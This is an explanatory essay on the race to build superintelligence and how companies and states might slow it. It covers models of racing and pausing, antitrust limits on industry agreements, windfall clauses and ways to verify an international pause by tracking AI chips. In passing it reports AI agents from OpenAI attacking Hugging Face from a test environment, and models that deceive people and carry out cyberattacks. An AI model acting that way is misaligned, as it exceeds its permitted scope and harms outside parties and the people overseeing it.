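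Katzke and Futerman consider three ways for America to avoid this danger and find none satisfactory. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no need to race. America might try to hide the project, but the project would need too much electricity, equipment and staff to stay secret. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, which would mean a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

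Even a country that won the race and kept control of its AI could lose its political system, so an American project to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States. The few people in charge of the AI would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. They would also have developed it quickly and in secret, without public oversight.

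In the worked example, a high risk changes the choice. Suppose racing carries a 90 percent risk for whoever wins, and slowing down reduces the developer's own risk to 80 percent. This is the same ten-point improvement as before, but it now doubles the value of winning, from 0.1 to 0.2. Slowing down is better even if the rival's victory is worth nothing, because a 50 percent chance of 0.2 is worth 0.10, while an 80 percent chance of 0.1 is worth 0.08.

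However, Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is, and their argument is weaker if the risk is small. They also recommend mutual restraint rather than a unilateral halt, because in their stag hunt a country that expects its rival to race does better to race too. They do not object to a country using AI to improve its factories or hospitals, so their argument counts much more against a government project to build superintelligence than against an ordinary product launch.

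### Would waiting cost more lives than it saved?

About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might live if superintelligence cured their diseases. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Bostrom first assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to build it immediately or never, building it would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

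The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If a successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would justify a risk of no more than 33 percent.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. His formula for the best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of disaster today and *r* is how quickly safety work reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and *m*₁ afterwards (1 in 1,400). If *t* is negative, waiting only leads to more deaths. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

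| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays make sense when the danger is high and safety work reduces it fairly slowly. If the work makes little progress, people die while they wait for little added safety, and if it makes rapid progress, they don't need to wait long.

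In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that researchers learn fastest once they can study the finished system. He therefore suggests that developers move quickly until they have such a system, then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out future generations, whom many people care about and whom Bostrom's earlier work emphasised. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept a large risk of dying soon for the chance to live a thousand years. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

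Bostrom accepts part of this criticism. In his introduction to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that choosing the best date would require considering other important factors. A reply in the discussion of the paper, apparently his, says that he would not endorse this point of view all things considered.

The table also assumes that someone can choose when the whole world gets superintelligence, but a single company controls only its own release. If a rival would launch a similar system two months later, the company's delay could postpone the cures by only two months, however long it waited. It would also give researchers only two extra months to make the first system safer.

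### Does "someone else will do it" excuse a developer?

Developers who fear AI sometimes justify building it by saying that others will do so anyway. That argument depends partly on how rivals would respond if one developer held back. In Gan's model of three racing companies, a near-halt by one made a catastrophe less likely, because its rivals did not fully take its place.

"Someone else would do it anyway" may not be much of an excuse. A hired killer is still a murderer even if the client had a second killer ready. But the philosopher Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, it will go to someone who would do the research more eagerly. A person who judged actions only by their results would tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning gave too little weight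 to George's convictions and to the fact that he would be doing the work himself.

A company that fears AI but develops it is in a similar position to George. Its best defence is that someone *worse* would take its place, which is harder to show than that someone would. The company would have to be more careful than its replacement, and the benefit of that extra care would have to outweigh any pressure the company put on others to hurry.

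The excuse also covers only what others would have done. A company that matches its rival's latest model can argue that the public would have faced a similar system anyway, but one that releases the most powerful model in the world can't say this about its new capabilities, at least until someone else is ready to release them. Releasing such a model also gives rivals a product to study and a reason to catch up.

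If each of five companies continues because it expects the other four to, each may be right about the others, but together they keep the race going. This gives them a reason to seek an agreement. It does not oblige any one of them to stop alone, although a person may still refuse to take part, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project.

### Getting ahead in order to slow down

A leader might escape some of these difficulties by getting further ahead and using part of its lead to work on safety. Dario Amodei described this strategy in a ChinaTalk interview soon after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. If the United States were two years ahead of China, he said, it might spend six months making its AI safe and still be in front. If the two were level, each would have to worry about the other causing an accident as well as winning.

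A country can lengthen its lead by going faster, but this leaves it less time to be careful. Amodei therefore wanted to hold China back with export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, though he admitted the plan might be futile. In its paper *2028*, Anthropic called for tighter controls and for measures against distillation, and thought these might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cited a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

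This strategy may create a security dilemma, because China cannot be sure that America wants the extra time for safety. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei has also written about using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They think such language gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security. China might respond by spending more on chips, stealing more research or, in the worst case, attacking.

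Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the export controls and still has not caught up. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, also rejects keeping the lead small so as not to alarm China. He adds that anyone who wants a small lead can't complain that safety rules would shrink it.

These are good replies to the claim that export controls will make China build better chips. They are less convincing about war, because a government that tolerates being behind in a commercial technology might not tolerate a rival about to become invincible. The danger of war would probably grow as superintelligence seemed closer, which is also when America would most want to use its lead.

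A single American company may not be able to use the country's lead over China to slow down. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI or Google could overtake it before any Chinese company did. Amodei answered that a law could bind all the American companies at once. Without one, export controls could widen the gap with China while the American companies raced each other as fast as before. The government might not want to slow down either, since Trump sees America's lead as a reason not to cooperate with China.

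Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a front-runner to spend its lead on extra precautions. Such a delay needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to turn into a permanent ban. He fears that a government moratorium could last too long, or exempt the armed forces and push AI development into secret military projects. But he notes that current leads are only a few months.

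### How much would safety rules cost the leader?

Many safety rules would not require a pause. In 2025 Alexander estimated the cost of bills in California and New York that would make the biggest developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He thought the tests might cost a company $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delays, staff and extra complexity would bring the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He allowed another 1 percent for future rules on outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

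Alexander put America's advantage in computing power at ten to one. If safety rules made training 2 percent more expensive, this would fall to about 9.8 to one. He also estimated that the full advantage amounted to one to two years of progress. On that scale, the rules would set America back three to six days.

Stricter precautions would delay America longer. By the same reckoning, a rule that made all training 20 percent more expensive would set America back one to two months. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about the same percentage to the computing power needed to run its models. A rule that doubled the cost of training would set America back four to seven months, which could erase its average lead over Chinese models.

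Alexander's estimate is rough, but even if he is wrong by a factor of five, the rules he considered would delay the United States by only about a month. He thinks chip exports matter far more, because selling advanced chips freely to China could cut the American advantage to about two to one. Some safety rules might even protect the lead, for instance by making it harder for spies to steal a model.

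He is more worried about rules for the businesses that use AI. A Colorado law, for example, requires schools, hospitals and companies to assess whether their AI systems discriminate. China hopes to win by using AI more widely, so he thinks burdens on ordinary users could help it more than safety tests at a few rich companies would.

### How long could a leader stop?

If a leader stops completely, a follower may take longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader (diffusion).

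Suppose the leader is 60 points ahead on some scale, and the follower gains ten points a month, eight by copying and two through its own research. If the leader stopped, the follower would take about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six its current pace implies, because there is less left to copy as the gap shrinks. By the time it is 30 points behind, copying adds only four points a month, and near the end it has to rely almost entirely on its own research.

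Gan took the 12 months as an assumption from the AI Futures Project and used it to calculate how much the follower must depend on the leader. Copying would have to supply 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. If the follower had kept pace through its own research alone, it would catch up in six months. So the leader has a year to spare only if its rival depends that heavily on copying.

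Gan also calculates the chance that either country causes a catastrophe during takeoff, the period when AI overtakes human scientists. In this calculation, the follower races at full speed throughout. The results depend on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, for instance by using its AI to stop the rival project.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries carry on to the end |
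|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Puts 5% of computing power into making AI more capable and 25% into safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Limits the danger in any one month | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for its research | 87% | 97% |

Without a foreign rival, the monthly limit would reduce the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule on older models would reduce it to 68 percent. With a rival, if the first country to finish ends the danger, the monthly limit would raise the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the rule on older models would raise it to 87 percent. Both policies slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower has time to catch up and the world faces two very dangerous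 projects at once. If finishing first does not end the other country's danger, neither policy increases the overall risk.

A rule that works well within one country can also let a foreign rival take the lead. In Gan's earlier model of three companies, the preferred rule cut capability research to 0.06 percent of their computing power, but a foreign rival would then overtake them after about 13.6 months. The companies would need to devote at least 0.85 percent to stay ahead until they finished.

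The model gives some support for lengthening a lead before using it to pause. If the leader halved the rate at which the follower learnt from it, it could pause for about 15 months instead of 12, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29 to 18 percent. If it instead halved the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for export controls, the chance would fall only to 24 percent. Gan leaves out the costs of these measures and assumes the follower never retaliates.

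They also assume that the first to finish ends the danger. If it doesn't, a 12-month pause helps very little unless the follower becomes safer too. Gan finds that if the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 94 to 47 percent. A leader that pauses alone therefore has good reason to share its safety research while keeping its capabilities research secret. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

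## Can companies agree to slow down?

A company that slows down alone may fall behind a rival, but it can keep its position if the rival slows down too. AI companies could agree among themselves to slow down, or a government could require them all to do so. Even as competitors, they have some reason to agree, because a disaster at one company could ruin the others.

### When slowing down pays

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a law requiring it. Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate, which raises the "safety threshold", the level of AI that people can handle safely. This threshold rises more slowly than AI can advance at full speed.

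There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced company goes above it, both face the same risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's AI improves.

In the model, the companies can race, which means that both always go at full speed. Or they can pace themselves, which means that the leader waits for the follower to catch up and then both advance only as fast as safety does. The hazard determines which pattern can last:

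- **Low hazard:** The companies race. An agreement to pace would collapse, because either company would gain by breaking away.
- **Intermediate hazard:** Either pattern can last. Both companies would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- **High hazard:** Only pacing can last, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Suppose the hazard, the yearly risk of losing everything, is the same however far the companies are above the threshold, and safety advances at half of full speed. Profits grow by 10 percent a year when both companies race and by only 5 percent when both pace, but pacing carries no hazard. A hazard of 5 percent cancels out the extra growth from racing, so joint pacing does as well as joint racing at that level and better if the hazard is higher.

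This calculation compares two outcomes but does not test whether either is an equilibrium, in which neither company could gain by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's own profit by 30 percent and lowers its rival's by 20 percent, so each gains 10 percent when both race. A leader that drops to half speed gives up 15 percent a year in growth. If it expects its rival to keep racing, it will slow down only if the hazard is above 15 percent. When the hazard is between 5 and 15 percent, the companies can get stuck in a race that neither wants.

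A company that slows down on its own can lose only a little profit. In one of the paper's examples from the intermediate range, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns about 1.5 percent less than one that races throughout. A company that cares only about profit would still keep racing to avoid that loss.

In the model, companies would race forever at a low hazard of 4 percent a year, even though that adds up to a one in three chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

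Pacing also has to start early. If AI is already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth, and the existing systems would stay dangerous in the meantime. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed, pacing would reduce the companies' growth by only 2 percent a year.

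### Hidden progress

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice at once that a company has broken an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and releasing it. During the delay, a company that cheats builds a lead, which it keeps even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

The table continues the example above, using the paper's formulas and assuming that companies discount future profits by 15 percent a year.

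| Yearly hazard | What can last if progress is public | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | Pacing cannot last |
| 5.5% | Racing or pacing | 6 months |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 1 year |
| 8% | Racing or pacing | 3 years |
| 16% | Pacing | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay. For this to work, the evaluators would have to tell rivals, not just the company's own board, whether the company had sped up.

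Both companies in the model know the hazard, but real developers disagree about how dangerous AI is. In this example, a company that estimated the hazard at 2 percent would race even if its rival estimated it at 10 percent.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so and if they gain a lot when everyone cooperates. It also helps if a company loses little when others cheat, gains little by cheating itself, and suffers along with the rest when nobody cooperates. The last four of these five conditions correspond to the four payoffs in a stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma, so a policy can help by changing any one of them. Joint safety research, for example, increases what companies gain by cooperating.

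### Three earlier attempts

Biologists paused some of their own research in the 1970s. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they understood the risks. Berg later said that everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that let most of the experiments resume. The American government turned these rules into official guidelines the following year.

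That moratorium lasted about seven months and covered a short list of experiments. Most of the scientists worked at universities and depended on public funding, so they risked being beaten to a discovery but not losing a business. They were also waiting for a specific event, a meeting to agree on precautions. AI companies have far more money at stake, and it is harder to say when they would know enough to continue.

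OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Such a promise could end a race just when it was becoming most dangerous, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it has continued to compete.

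In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading developer announced a pause, and Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

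GPT-4 remained the leading model for nearly a year even without a pause, so product launches alone would not have shown whether the companies had paused. A promise to pause for six months would have been of little use without some way to inspect the companies' work.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

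### The calls of 2026

The most recent campaign began among the companies' own staff. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, by an early count, and nearly 1,400 had signed by mid-September. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's, Jared Kaplan. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down on their own, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

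The statement doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask companies to stop training models. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

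Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk were quick to praise the essay. Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

Musk's version could make an agreement harder to keep. It would lengthen the time between developing an AI system and showing it to others, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model that delay weakens pacing. It would also not address the danger from systems that companies use internally, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face from a test environment.

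Embedded evaluators could make a later promise to slow down believable, though they do not slow anything down by themselves. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October. It adds that Anthropic and its competitors continued to announce more powerful models after the September essay.

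### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September is the nearest thing to a joint agreement so far. The signers came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of protection:

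- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release
- a team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest and makes sure problems get fixed

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't require a common auditor or testing method, so each company could choose an auditor and a test that suited it. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI, so Gan expects it not to change the pace of the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

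The accord's regular meetings may turn out to be its most useful part, because companies that later want to agree on a slower pace will need somewhere to do it. The accord has not led to a joint limit on speed. Each delay since then has been a single company's decision, such as Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model.

### Would an agreement be legal?

Rival companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1969 the government sued the big American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case. Unlike the car makers, AI companies would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than a safer one, but good intentions are not much of a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court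 that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court ruled that companies cannot excuse an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would make a very similar argument. Common testing standards are easier to defend, since companies can still compete to meet them first. A shared limit on computing power or a joint delay would be much riskier legally. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

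The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan under competition law, and Congress could exempt safety agreements from that law. American companies can also lobby together for regulation without breaking it. They therefore have more freedom to ask for a legal limit on the pace of AI development than to agree on one themselves, and a legal limit would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

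### Companies that stay out

Each company would like its rivals to slow down while it carries on. An agreement could discourage this by taking effect only once every major competitor had signed, so that no company would have to slow down before the others. But a single company could then block the agreement by refusing to sign, and Mark Zuckerberg has already argued that the industry does not need a general slowdown.

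An agreement among fewer companies might work for a while if they were far enough ahead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the most advanced AI and that others will find it hard to catch up. But the size of their lead would limit how long they could wait. Open-weight models were only months behind in AISI's hacking tests, so if the two companies paused for a year, somebody else could take the lead.

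Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei now thinks self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that did not comply could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

### Are the leaders protecting themselves?

Companies that are ahead have a reason to support a slowdown. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei said so. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

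Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its design. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies agree to let the follower catch up, so the leader gives up its advantage. A rule that limited every company to the same rate of progress would keep the leader in front for as long as it lasted. Expensive tests could also keep out new companies. The law Amodei proposes would apply only to the most advanced developers, so smaller companies could keep catching up until they reached the same level.

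Anthropic's decision to delay its next model also gives its rivals time to catch up, which a company would not do if it only wanted to protect its position. The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much, though. Parekh noted in *AI* (2026) that the company's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but investors do not always punish a company for being cautious.

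### Rules for every American developer

A law could slow all American developers at once. That would remove both the fear of losing to a domestic rival and the problem with competition law. The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan used, judged in August 2026 that strict regulation could nearly halve the chance of catastrophe.

Amodei's proposals for such a law became stricter during 2026. In June, he compared AI models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

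These rules would have done little about models that companies kept to themselves. By November, Amodei wanted regulators to be able to stop training and internal use as well, according to Diario TI. A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using it internally. It would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators would block models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power but has not said what the levels should be.

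Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, about a fifth of what Amodei wants the law to require. The gap suggests that a company may accept much more caution when its competitors have to accept it too. Amodei also describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a ban or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Punto Informatico, the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more likely to pass an AI law, but Trump could veto it.

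States could act sooner, as California and New York already have. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. thezvi agrees on both points but adds that liability alone is not enough. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds everything it owns, so the threat of being sued gives it too little reason to prevent one.

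### Sharing the prize

A *windfall clause*, a company's promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, would also reduce the pressure to race. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020. Signing one costs little now because such profits are unlikely.

Bova and colleagues calculate whether companies would want to sign a clause that commits the winner to give away part of the prize. One example is the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, with three companies, an enmity of 1 and skills between 0 and 2, when nobody yet knows who is ahead. Without a clause, the average risk of disaster is 53 percent and each company's expected payoff is about 0.16. If all three pledge half the prize to causes, and value money given to those causes at 60 percent of money they keep, the risk falls to 38 percent and the expected payoff rises to 0.29.

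Each company is more likely to lose the race than to win it, and the clause works like insurance against losing. If the companies pledged the whole prize, they would have no reason to cut corners. The risk would fall to zero and the expected payoff would rise to 0.6.

A company that knows it is ahead may still want to sign the clause. If its lead in skill is 0.4, it can expect a payoff of 0.4 without it and about 0.51 if everyone pledges half. But a company with a lead of 0.9 already has a 90 percent chance of winning safely, and signing would reduce its payoff to 0.8. Bova and colleagues find that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning their position in the race, but a company this far ahead would.

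One proposal is a clause committing the company that wins an AI race to give away part of its winnings. The clause would apply only if every competitor had signed it, so that no company gives away its winnings while its rivals keep theirs. The proposal relies on the winner being able to divide up the prize. That is easy with money, but if the prize is power over other companies or governments, a donation to charity would do little to reassure the losers.

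## What would a pause between rival states require?

A pause here means a moratorium on the most advanced AI that lasts at least a year, and in some proposals decades. A law can slow every AI company in one country but cannot bind a foreign rival, so the United States and China could stop together only under an agreement that each expected the other to keep. They would have to define what must stop, check that it has stopped, leave enough time to respond if one side starts again, and give both sides a reason to stay in.

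### What would have to stop?

One way to define a pause is as a limit on the size of training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty with such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like today's methods.

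The MIRI treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models far weaker than the leading ones of 2026. People could still use existing models.

A limit on operations weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a permitted training run could produce a model that would have needed 27 times the limit at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They admit that restricting research is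 "normally a bad idea".

Governments could instead limit what AI can do. Under Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China would jointly raise a limit on AI abilities, then hold it for several years. This targets the danger more directly, but inspectors can measure a model's abilities only after training, and they may miss some. By contrast, they can count a training run's operations in advance.

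### How could each side check?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when a ban has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that also did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learnt how big the programme was only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

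AI should be easier to check than biological research in one respect, because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, while a laboratory can grow germs with fairly ordinary equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task of checking into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones.

For known chips, each government would declare its data centres. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They would then have to find out what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an audit could work. The operator declares which programs and data it used, and inspectors rerun a sample on separate computers that both sides trust. Power meters show roughly how much calculation the data centre did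 in total. If the readings suggest 100 units and the declared jobs add up to 80, the operator has to explain the other 20. Devices on the cables between chips and records kept by the chips themselves could provide further checks.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. As a last resort, governments could stop production.

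Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Epoch AI used public records and satellite images to locate the large data centres that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to their owners, but knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Intelligence agencies could find many more. But Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites may miss a data centre that uses less than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

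A site of that size could badly damage an agreement. If each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, a typical rate, 10,000 of them would reach MIRI's limit in about three days, while 16 would take about five years. The MIRI treaty bans groups of more than 16 outside monitored sites, but a slightly larger group costs only about $500,000 and would fit in a cupboard. Governments would depend mostly on sales records, informers and spies to find it. Informers can expose a secret programme, as Pasechnik did, but he defected some 15 years after the Soviet expansion began.

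### Which methods are ready?

Inspections could start at once if governments let the inspectors in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that inspections are ready to use, but notes that they take a lot of labour and do not allow continuous monitoring of a site. The table also draws on Baker and colleagues and on *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

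| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Chips missing from declared sites | Ready |
| Whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and spying | Hidden sites and false declarations | Ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Chips missing from declared sites | Fairly well established |
| Sudden requests to send back a chip | Chips that the buyer has passed on | New |
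| Power meters and reruns of training | Undeclared or falsely described work | Needs new sensors, trusted computers and research |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Needs design and testing |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Some exist, but a state could probably defeat them |

Baker and colleagues thought cheats could probably get round the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. Scott Alexander is more optimistic, saying in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years. He is not a neutral judge, because he helped to write Plan A and has recommended grants for organisations working on the technology.

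The missing tools matter less if the pause is strict. When inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing, they can insist that its owner switch it off and check that it stays off. Inspectors need the tools mainly so that companies can keep serving customers while they stop developing stronger models. Without the tools, a pause would be much more expensive, and fewer governments would accept it.

A ban on research would be harder to check than a limit on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan people's conversations with AI models for signs of forbidden work. Inspectors could also review training data. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, and think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

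### Can inspections make a country less safe?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security, as Gan notes. A country can cheat if inspectors see too little, but inspectors who see a lot may learn where its defences are weak. In the 1990s, for example, American intelligence agencies used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. Sometimes no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

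An inspector in a data centre might steal a model, learn how to attack the site or discover what the armed forces use it for. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a review from Oxford, lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main obstacles to checking compliance with an AI agreement. It also lists the difficulty a country would have in proving that it has no secret data centre.

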